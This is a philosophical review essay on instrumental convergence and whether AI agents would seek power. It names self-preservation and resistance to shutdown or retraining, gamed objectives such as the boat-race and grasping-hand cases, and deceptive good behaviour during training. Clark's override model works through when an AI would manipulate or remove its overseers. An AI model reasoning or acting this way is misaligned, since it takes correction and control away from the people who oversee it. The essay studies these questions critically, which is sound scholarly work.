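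Each must hold however we draw the utility function, provided the draw meets the three conditions. Whether power passes these tests depends on what "a wider range" means, and Tarsney tries four definitions.

| Definition of more power | What it requires | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to adjust each one in any direction | Absolute |
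| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

The result for inclusion (Proposition 1) holds because extra lotteries cannot make the agent worse off, and for some utility functions one of them will be the best available. For other utility functions the extra lotteries are useless and the agent is indifferent, which is why convergence is not absolute. Interiority (Proposition 2) removes this indifference for every agent that prefers some outcomes to others. Such an agent can improve on whatever lottery it would have chosen in the weaker position by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

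Several items on Bostrom's list fit these definitions. An agent that has been destroyed can't affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. An agent that survives can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Free information never shrinks the range, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may help with almost any goal. That would make them a case of interiority, though Tarsney regards this as more of an idealisation than the other two.

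Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that such results are too easy. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and at no cost, then it is useful, but so are cost-free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the propositions also tell us what agents will give up. If one position beats another by interiority, every maximiser with real preferences will accept some small risk of a bad outcome for a chance to reach it. This prediction about behaviour does not follow from the meaning of "power".

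A more serious limitation is that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. Taking a job in one city means giving up a job in another, so neither choice includes everything the other offers. Tarsney therefore relaxes the definitions by ignoring which outcomes the agent can influence and considering only the shape of their range. Two positions then confer equal power if they differ only in the labels on the outcomes.

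This relaxation weakens the predictions. For example, an agent may have to choose between going up and going down, with three possible outcomes. Going up gives them fixed probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels on the first two outcomes, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two available from going down. Going down therefore confers more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down (Proposition 3). Permuted interiority does make the agent more likely to choose the more powerful position, because it guarantees extra room in every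 direction (Proposition 4). Even then, some agents will choose the less powerful position because it offers what they want.

### Why no complete ranking of power predicts choice

All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves (Proposition 5) that no definition can both rank every pair and predict what a random agent is likely to choose.

A case with four outcomes illustrates the proof. One path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The other path lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that is content with every outcome but one does better on the first path, where it is certain to get an outcome it accepts, than on the second, where its chance is at most 5/6. An agent that is content with only one outcome should take the second path, because its chance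 of getting that outcome is 1/2 there and only 1/3 on the first.

| Agent | Utilities of the four outcomes | Expected utility of striking out | Expected utility of boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent strikes out the one outcome it dislikes and is certain to be satisfied. If it boosted instead, the bad outcome would keep a probability of 1/6. The hard-to-please agent wants only one outcome and has a better chance of getting it by boosting it. We can't infer from an agent's type which outcomes it likes, since the bad outcome, or the good one, could be any of the four. Even forecasters who are completely ignorant of which outcomes the agent likes should therefore predict striking out if they expect mostly easy-to-please agents, and boosting if they expect mostly hard-to-please ones. Strictly,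 drawing only one type of agent would break the condition that no region of utility functions has probability zero, but we can come as close as we like to drawing only one type without breaking it.

An agent strikes out if the utilities of its two middling outcomes add up to more than those of its best and worst outcomes, and it boosts if they add up to less. If we draw the four utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the two cases are equally likely, so the forecaster can do no better than guess at random.

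A numerical score for power does not help predict which path an agent will choose. Tarsney considers one natural candidate, which takes the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes and averages it over all the sets. In the four-outcome case, striking out and boosting both score exactly 31/48, yet each type of agent clearly prefers one of them. To predict the choice, we would need to know something about the process that produced the agent's goals. We would need to know whether the agent is satisfied with most outcomes or only a few, but not which outcomes it values.

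### When near-absolute power is within reach

Prediction becomes easier when an agent could gain almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose its favourite outcome, so no maximiser would prefer to be in any other position. The easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please agent would disagree about striking out and boosting, but both would take absolute power if they could get it without giving anything up. Absolute power is unlikely in practice, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so an agent would find near-absolute power almost as attractive.

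How much an agent would risk to gain power depends on what it already has. Put the agent's best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and suppose that a successful attempt would bring about the best and a failed one the worst. An agent whose current prospects are worth 0.3 will make the attempt if its chance of success is above 30 per cent, while one whose prospects are worth 0.95 needs a chance above 95 per cent. We can therefore predict power-seeking most confidently in an agent that is capable enough to have a good chance of success and expects little if it does not try. If future agents live in a world like ours, with many competing parties, even the strongest may have no prospect of near-absolute power, and seeking power may mean giving up other things they want. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence would then be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

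One agent can have more power in this sense without others having less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that the group would accept anyone's suggestion. Each friend then has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power would also have reason to take it from others.

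An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, as many people do. If we allow for such preferences, no goal can be absolutely convergent, because an agent could always be sufficiently averse to pursuing it. Tarsney suspects that weaker forms of convergence would still hold, since someone who knows nothing about the agent should consider attraction to power as likely as aversion to it. This reasoning applies only if we really are that ignorant. Tarsney offers no argument that the goals of actual AI agents will be anything like random, but remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

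### The biases of random desires

Gallow starts from a similar idea but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. One reason is that Gallow assumes the agent may care about which path it took to an outcome, whereas the agent in Tarsney's trees is indifferent between paths that lead to the same outcome. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize resources, and Gallow argues that a forecaster should not rule this out in advance.

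Gallow then draws the agent's desires at random. Each way the world could turn out, including what the agent does, gets a value. These values are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. In any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is watering a plant. With n acts to choose from, the agent picks any given one with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four, so a forecaster cannot exclude any act, however odd.

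Three biases do appear, and each gives some choices better odds than others.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several random values, which tends to be middling and so is less likely to be the highest when there are three or more acts. Suppose two acts each have a certain result and a third is an even gamble between two other results, and we draw all the values from the same normal distribution. The gamble is the best choice about 30 per cent of the time, and each of the certain acts about 35 per cent of the time. In Gallow's example, the probabilities for the three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. The bias is small and does not clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. It might even count against self-improvement, because an agent that improves its own intelligence cannot easily foresee what it will do afterwards.

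The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between two prizes, a and b. If it changes its desires now, it will certainly choose a. If it keeps them, it will choose whichever prize it currently prefers. The agent may also care whether its desires change, so it has three outcomes to compare: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If we draw the values of all three from the same distribution, the best outcome involves keeping its desires two times out of three. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list and expects the bias to hold in many other decisions. It may give an agent reason to resist being shut down for retraining.

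The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. In a game that Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", a different prize is on offer each day, and the game ends when the agent takes one. If there are ten prizes, and the agent must take the last one if it has waited that long, only one of its ten possible plans involves taking a prize on the first day. The random agent therefore waits on the first day nine times in ten. The reasoning is the same as in the two-door example, but with more options. The probability is the same for an agent that picks the best overall plan and sticks to it as for one that predicts its own later choices and works backwards, although in general the size of the bias may differ between them.

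Gallow shows that this third bias can lead an agent to risk its survival, even though it can look like a drive to survive. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option. Predictions about how the agent would treat people need the same caution. Humans might threaten its future options, but a world with many other decision-makers may also present it with more decisions.

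Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but is still very unlikely to say either. Similarly, a bias might make an agent more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without making extermination likely. Gallow concludes that the biases offer at best weak support for the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default, and that learning more requires empirical work on the desires AI systems will have.

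The case against convergence is weaker than these examples may suggest. The even odds between two acts apply to one-off choices, but an agent planning for years will face long sequences of choices. In sequences, Gallow's third bias can be large, as the nine-in-ten figure shows. It is also the bias closest to what Turner et al. and Tarsney call power. The main disagreement is over whether surviving or acquiring resources generally leads to more choices in the situations real agents would face. These formal results don't settle that question, because each takes the situation as given. Gallow acknowledges that there is a natural way to spread probabilities over possible desires but no obvious way to spread them over possible decisions.

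### What does it take to promote a goal?

An informal version of the argument is that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any agent has a reason to acquire them. The philosopher Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this depends on what it means to promote a goal, which the argument's defenders have not explained. Other philosophers have argued in the same way as these defenders but reached less alarming conclusions. John Rawls, for example, argued that people have reason to want certain "primary goods" whatever their idea of a good life.

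An act is naturally said to promote a goal if it makes success more likely, but this definition needs a baseline, and two candidates fail. The first is doing nothing. By this baseline, doing nothing never promotes a goal, although it is sometimes the best way to get what you want. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will be hired unless he pesters the department. The second baseline is what the agent would otherwise have done. Suppose an email to either the chair or the dean would secure the job, and the applicant would write to the dean if he did not write to the chair. Writing to the chair then guarantees success but doesn't raise his chances, so by this baseline it doesn't promote his goal.

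Sharadin solves this by making every such claim a comparison between two specific acts. Writing to the chair promotes the goal of getting the job if the alternative is writing to the president, who dislikes such emails, but not if the alternative is writing to the dean. Alarming claims can become harmless once the comparison is explicit. For example, a man named Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, almost whatever he wants, but this should worry his neighbours only if they expect him to face that choice.

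Whether acquiring an extreme amount of resources promotes an agent's goal also depends on the alternative. It would promote almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an agent will rarely have only those two options. Sharadin suggests that we could even ensure agents have other options by guaranteeing each one a basic income. The claim that would imply danger is that an extreme amount promotes almost any goal better than a moderate amount, and Sharadin thinks this is false. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

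Sharadin distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. Having extra resources can make even a modest success more certain, as Bostrom's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips suggests. Someone who wants to buy gum might use a million dollars to hire a bodyguard for the trip to the shop. But pursuing an extreme amount of resources takes time, would delay buying the gum, and can fail in ways that a modest effort cannot. Gallow likewise argues that a billionaire's money would be useful, but that for most people trying to get it is not worth the time and the risk of failure. The distinction matters even for an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More resources would always be useful to this agent, because its goal has no natural stopping point, but a bid for an extreme amount could still leave it with fewer digits than a cautious plan would.

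Sharadin also considers a different account of promotion, on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, even if the agent will never finish. On this account, the case for convergence is weaker still, because acquiring resources does not itself bring the world closer to matching a goal unless having resources is part of that goal. But this account seems badly suited to forecasting. A maximiser that expected a bigger computer to let it count more grains in the end would have a reason to get one, whether or not buying it counted as promoting the goal.

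Sharadin's demand for explicit comparisons is easier to accept, and the formal results already meet it. The agent at the two doors compares left with right, and the agents in Tarsney's trees compare one position with another. But a forecaster who relies on these results has to say which options the agent will have, what it must give up to pursue each, and how likely each is to succeed. Tarsney's case of near-absolute power covers one situation, in which the prize is so large that most agents would accept large sacrifices to get it. For an agent choosing between moderate and extreme resources, with ordinary sacrifices and risks, the forecaster would also need to know how much more the agent values an extreme result than a moderate one.

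## Does it follow that trained AI agents will seek power?

A real AI agent does not get its goals from a random draw. Developers train it, and if the training gives it goals, it probably gives it several at once. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that forecasts of catastrophe skip over this, because writers use the name "instrumental convergence" for claims of very different strength. Applied to power, the claims are:

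- **Goal realisation.** Having power would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a sure getaway, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Goal realisation concerns goals one at a time, but an agent chooses in light of everything it cares about. This is consistent with expected utility theory. If the stolen money is worth 10 to someone and the wrong done to others counts as a loss of 50, a maximiser will not rob the bank. A forecaster who knew only that money is useful would miss that loss.

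The inference to catastrophic goal pursuit is even harder to support. Nearly everyone wants a salary, but few people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would expect to fail and partly because they find the prospect unappealing.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith interprets the human case differently. People live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws, and most routes to power take more effort and risk than they are worth. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For an agent far more capable than the people around it, many kinds of power might be as easy to get as that cheque. This is a good reply to the claim that human restraint shows that intelligent agents are naturally modest. It is less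 effective against the bank example, because picking up the cheque hurts nobody. An agent that could gain power easily may still hold back because it cares about others, and how much a trained agent would care is the point in dispute.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

The theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that optimal agents avoid shutdown under most ways of shuffling rewards among states. Thorstad objects that this is premise shifting, because shutdown avoidance doesn't show that an AI system is likely to try to take control of humanity. It would be a reply to someone who said that people could simply switch off a system that was already trying.

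Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they do not prove it. Their definition of power does not imply it either, because an agent that becomes better able to achieve its goals has gained power in their sense, even if its goal is to save the whales. Shutdown avoidance would lead to catastrophe if an agent could stay switched on only by controlling everyone who might switch it off. Whether such control is necessary depends on the agent's situation, and the theorem does not establish that it is.

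Thorstad's objection about threat durability uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

For example, suppose an agent can end up in one of three ordinary states or be shut down, and we draw its values at random, as in the two-door example. The probability that its favourite state is shutdown is 1/4. If twelve Dreamland states replace the shutdown state, there are fifteen states in all, and the probability that its favourite is in Dreamland is 12/15.

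| What replaces ordinary activity | Chance that the agent prefers it to the three ordinary states |
|---|---|
| One shutdown state | 1/4 |
| Twelve harmless states, valued independently | 12/15 |
| Twelve harmless states that always share one value | 1/4 |

A defender of the theorem could accept that agents would choose Dreamland, but then designers would have an easy way to make them harmless, and the threat would not last. More plausibly, the defender will say that a sophisticated agent would see that counting one flock of sheep is much like counting another, and would value all twelve states about equally. The probability then falls back to 1/4. But in that case the number of states does not settle what an agent will prefer, and the original argument relied on shutdown being one state among many. The defender could add that outcomes in the outside world differ in ways agents tend to care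 about, while dreams do not. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about the agents' goals, which the counting was supposed to make unnecessary.

The objection Thorstad calls motivational inertness concerns the shuffling itself. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, an agent can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Thorstad gives it these values:

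| | Shutdown | Start | Left entrance | Two further states on the left | Right entrance | Two further states on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| One shuffle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 3 |
| Another shuffle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 |

With its original values, the agent shuts itself down. After the first shuffle of those values it goes right, and after the second it goes left. If the agent cares only about the average value it gets over the long run, shutdown is strictly best in only about a fifth of possible shuffles. But the agent we have acts on its own values, so we can't predict what it will do from how agents with shuffled values would behave.

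The shuffles could still matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of them, since developers who trained many such agents would then get many that avoid shutdown. Thorstad doubts that the existence of these shuffles means the agent could easily have had one. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values reversed. Adding blackmail and murder as options multiplies the shuffles that favour crime, but it does not make this person more likely to have become a criminal. Upbringing does not assign values at random, and Thorstad expects that reasonably well-chosen training would not either.

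That comparison assumes that AI training resembles a decent upbringing, which is uncertain. But it shows that we need evidence about what training could produce. A shuffle is relevant to a forecast if a small accident in training could have produced it.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar try to identify the goals that training could have produced. They define a training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions during training were the best available. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

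Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so a goal that fits the training still fits if those rewards are shuffled. Krakovna and Kramar use this fact to study an agent that meets a new situation in which it can shut down or keep running. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can return to some other states repeatedly.

Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 10. Another state gives a reward of 1, and the agent could visit it often enough to collect the equivalent of five visits after discounting. Shutting down is worth 10 and carrying on is worth 5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 50. A swap like this turns any goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on, and there is one such swap for each state that the agent can revisit often enough. With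 n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 goals that favour one option over the other favour avoiding shutdown, so with nine states the share is at least 90 per cent.

The proof needs strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. They include that the agent has learned a goal, that it cares enough about the future, and that it cannot get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Under this last assumption, training has not constrained how the agent values the states it can now reach, so the earlier counting argument applies again.

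They also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. CoinRun gives reason to doubt this, because the agent's mistake was systematic. It went where the coin had always been. If training picked at random from all the functions that fit the data, machine learning would hardly work, because far more of those functions fail on new cases than succeed. The agent that runs to the end of the level might still have reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't get there once it is off. But that forecast is based on knowing the goal the agent learned, so it doesn't require assuming that training picked the goal at random.

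Alexander Turner, the original theorem's lead author, now warns readers not to rely on it. In a note added in May 2023 to an introductory post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The problem is how the post treats reward. During training, reward is a signal that adjusts the system to make some behaviour more likely. Training need not produce an agent that wants reward, let alone one that follows the optimal policy for getting it. The original paper left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work, and Turner thinks the follow-up paper on retargetable decision-makers treats reward more realistically. These objections remove one reason to expect trained agents to seek power, but they are not evidence that trained agents won't.

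### The argument from the difficulty of alignment

Carlsmith's case does not depend on the theorems. In the version that Thorstad discusses, it has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
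4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises, and Carlsmith states it as a claim about misaligned planners rather than about goals in general. In one of his examples, an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. He calls this behavior misaligned but not power-seeking. It would become power-seeking if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted the operators who came to remove it. His thesis is that we should by default expect a system to seek power in at least some circumstances if it plans in pursuit of faulty objectives and understands the world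 well enough to see how power could help it achieve them.

Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. The grid system might plan cleverly for town A and never consider a plan that involves seizing anything, or it might consider such plans and rate them very low. Training will select strongly against any power-seeking that people can see, and may produce these habits. Carlsmith is doubtful because a planner of this kind would have to keep overlooking something useful according to its own model of the world, which "feels to me like a delicate dance".

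There are two main reasons to expect faulty objectives. First, developers often train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system may get good at the proxy without doing what they want. For example, an AI system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course drove its boat in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. When people rated how well a simulated hand grasped an object, the system learned to make the hand only appear, from their viewpoint, to be grasping it. Second, even a perfect measure might not be enough, because training selects systems that score well, and a system can score well while pursuing a different goal that happened to coincide with high scores.

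Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but asks how large they have to be for the argument to work. An agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires an agent that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that could come to value some other goal enough to outweigh it. Thorstad finds no example of error on that scale, and notes that many of the known examples come from very simple systems. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake.

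Thorstad argues that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes. Thorstad's evidence is a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, based on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Thorstad told the model to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

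Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, is dated evidence, because developers have since released far more capable models that carry out long tasks on their own. It was also thin evidence from the start, since it shows how a model answered a question about an obvious atrocity, not what it did when a forbidden shortcut would have helped it finish a job. Carlsmith had already argued that a capable system will probably understand what people want, because understanding them is part of being capable, and that the hard part is getting it to pursue what they want. The conversation is good evidence against the idea that a machine will take every instruction with stupid literalness, but much weaker evidence about motivation.

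In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad raised the related objection that the models describe agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons against it. The orthogonality thesis allows for an agent that understands those reasons and is unmoved, but defenders who predict such an agent need to explain how training would produce it.

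*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers part of such an account, suggesting that training could reinforce the goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with a misaligned, far-reaching goal would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high rewards, so training would strengthen the misaligned goal. Once the system noticed that training was over, it would seek power more openly. If this is right, Carlsmith's point about selection against visible power-seeking is little reassurance. However, the mechanism explains how a misaligned goal could survive training, not how likely one is to arise. It also requires a system that can tell training from deployment and already cares about what happens after training.

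### An incentive that needs no count of goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid random goals altogether. The argument starts from the fact that people can override an AI agent. Let X be how much of its goal the agent expects to achieve if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability that somebody does, and L the expected loss if they do. The agent then expects to achieve

X − vL

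Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 100 if no one overrides it (X), the chance of an override is 0.1 (v), and an override would reduce the payoff by 60 (L). Its expected payoff is 94. If v fell to 0.05, the expected payoff would rise to 97. The agent would gain from a lower v whether the payoff was measured in paperclips or digits of pi, so the result does not depend on any distribution over goals. Clark presents this as an answer to Gallow, whose doubts about instrumental convergence concern what follows from desires drawn at random.

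The argument applies only to agents whose goals take time to achieve and require them to keep running. It also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which excludes agents with the incomplete preferences that Thornley describes. Most importantly, the agent must be what Clark calls settled, meaning that it sees no corrective value in being overridden. An agent that is unsure what its goal should be can learn from an override, and even an agent that is sure of its goal may expect its overseers to catch its mistakes. For either agent, an override could do more good than harm, which would make L negative. Clark acknowledges that people disagree about how many AI systems would be settled.

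Even a settled agent may do nothing about the override. Clark describes four responses: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers and removing them. Each has a downside. Suppose the agent that expects 94 could run a campaign to influence its overseers. The campaign lowers its payoff by 0.5 and has an even chance of halving the risk of an override, which would gain it 3. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the overseers notice and step in, the agent risks losing 60 instead of the 6 it already expected to lose. On average the campaign would leave it 4.4 worse off, so it complies. With the same goal but only a 1 per cent chance of being noticed, it would be 0.46 better off, so it goes ahead.

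Removing people is often a worse option for the agent, because they supply its electricity, hardware and repairs. In this example, the agent gains at most 6 by escaping the override. If it would lose more than that without those supplies, it would be worse off even after a successful takeover.

Clark argues that an agent that wants humanity to flourish has no reason to get rid of humanity, but may still have reason to manipulate the few people who can override it. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare, manipulating a few hundred overseers hardly changes the total. A goal that valued people's informed control for its own sake, or that forbade manipulation, would stop it. Thorstad's reasons not to rob a bank include fairness and the rule of law as well as other people's welfare, and on Clark's argument an agent that cared only about welfare might not be restrained enough.

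Clark argues that a weaker override would help any settled maximiser with a lasting goal to achieve that goal. This is an unusually broad form of what Thorstad calls goal realisation. Clark concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### What a forecaster must know about training

Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts the requirements for a rational takeover attempt by an AI system into three groups. The system must be able to plan in pursuit of goals, its goals must have the right structure, and its overall incentives must favour the attempt, which includes a realistic chance of success. Only the incentives depend much on the world outside the system. The other two requirements depend on its training, and a forecaster cannot infer them from the fact that power is useful. A system that cares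 only about finishing its current task, for example, has little use for power that would take years to acquire.

Forecasters also need to know which situations the training covered and what it penalised there. Carlsmith considers an argument that doesn't refer to goals or planning. The argument is that if a system reliably brings about some result in many complicated circumstances, and seeking power would bring about the same result in a new circumstance, we should expect the system to seek power there. This inference is reasonable if nothing in training discouraged power-seeking. Carlsmith grants that it is weaker if developers selected a system that produced the result without any power-seeking they could observe.

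How much weaker depends on what the system learned from being penalised. It may treat seizing control as out of bounds everywhere, or only where somebody might notice. Either lesson would produce the same behaviour in training, but the two lead to opposite forecasts for when nobody is watching. To choose between them, a forecaster would have to know how behaviour learned under supervision carries over to cases unlike those in training. This cannot be derived from theorems that assume nothing about the designers. Thorstad remarked in the 2024 paper that such theorems can show at most that designers need to use some judgement.

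## Is there more to practical reason than choosing means?

The forecasts discussed so far take an agent's final goals as given and predict how it would pursue them. Many philosophers think practical reason involves more than choosing means. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe it as the general human capacity to settle, by reflection, what one is to do. This description doesn't limit the reflection to means. If intelligent agents also reflect on their ends and sometimes change them, a forecast that holds those ends fixed could be wrong.

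But a critique of instrumental rationality can be correct without changing any forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing the button would be coherent, because it fits his aims and beliefs, but on many views he has no good reason to press it, because nuclear war is not worth having. Philosophers of practical reason often disagree about what he has reason to do, but his aims matter for predicting what he will do, even if they are worthless. A critique changes forecasts only if it shows how people will actually build some agents or how those agents will think.

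### Do means need a reason for the end?

Most philosophers find it obvious that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and argue only about whether it requires anything else. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a paper first published in 1997, asks where this requirement gets its authority. She concludes that nobody is required to take the means to their ends unless there are also some ends they are required to have. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, defends the Humean view against her. He presents the underlying worry roughly like this:

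1. An end gives someone a reason to take the means only if there is a reason for the end.
2. If all practical reason is instrumental, there is never a reason for a final end.
3. So if all practical reason is instrumental, nobody has a reason to do anything.

On this view, the fact that arsenic would kill the victim gives a poisoner a reason to buy it only if there is some reason to kill the victim. A Humean could add the principle that people ought to pursue what they want, but that principle is about ends, so it goes beyond instrumental reason.

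Korsgaard also argues that the Humean view risks becoming empty. If a person's ends are whatever they pursue, nobody can fail to pursue their ends, and a principle that nobody can break cannot guide anyone. Hubin compares such a principle to the command of the king in *The Little Prince*, who waits until evening to order the sun to set. He agrees that such a theory would be useless as guidance, and adds that it would be useless for prediction too. Shah makes a similar point, that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

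Hubin answers that Humeans can easily distinguish people's ends from what they do. In one of his examples, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps the peace, hoping that her mother will eventually relax, but only standing up to her would work. Amelia is pursuing harmony, which does not serve her end, so a Humean can advise her to act differently.

Hubin answers the demand for reasons behind final ends by comparing them to the most basic rule of a legal system. A statute is valid if a legislature passed it in accordance with more basic rules. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that this chain stops at a rule that people simply accept, which is neither valid nor invalid. Similarly, it made no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris was really a metre long. Hubin thinks the chain of reasons for acting stops in the same way at final ends.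 They are facts about an agent's psychology, and an act is rationally advisable if it serves them. He accepts that calling an act rational in this sense does not endorse it. For example, he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values give them.

A forecaster needs only Hubin's modest sense of "rational". Even if Korsgaard is right about where reasons come from, her argument is not evidence that a poisoner who lacks a good reason to poison someone will stop.

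Korsgaard's positive account is more psychological. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that to will an end is to commit oneself to taking the means. On her view, people who always let timidity, idleness or depression derail them never really will anything, and so do not exist as agents. A computer program that abandons every plan at the first distraction might not count as an agent either. But the account does not distinguish persistent agents with good ends from persistent agents with bad ones, and forecasts of danger are about persistent agents.

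A puzzle that the encyclopedia adapts from Lewis Carroll helps explain why norms alone predict so little. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but will not draw the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion must be true, but the Tortoise still will not draw it. Similarly, adopting the end of being instrumentally rational would not help someone who never takes the means to their ends. Both lack a disposition that no extra premise or end can replace. Norms about ends face the same difficulty. An AI agent might accept that its goal is bad and still pursue it, unless it also tends to change its goals when it comes to believe they are bad.

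### Working out what an end consists in

A person who is cold and looks for a cloak knows what would count as success. Someone who wants to give a child a good education has to decide what a good education is before choosing how to provide it. Aurel Kolnai in the 1960s and David Wiggins in the 1970s argued that much deliberation is of this second kind. Wiggins found the idea in Aristotle, who is often read as saying that we deliberate only about means. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle's phrase also covers things that are part of achieving an end. A painkiller causes relief from pain, but learning to read is part of a good education. The argument runs as follows:

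1. Many final ends are too vague to settle what would achieve them.
2. An agent cannot choose means to a vague end until it has made the end more specific.
3. Several specific versions may fit the original end, and comparing means does not show which to adopt.
4. So some practical reasoning is about ends.

Parents might know that a specialist music school is the best means to one version of a good education and a broad curriculum the best means to another, and still not know which version to want. Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, asks how anyone can make such a choice without being arbitrary. A person's other ends are relevant, which is part of both the difficulty and the solution. For example, parents who also value time with their child have a reason to prefer a version without boarding school.

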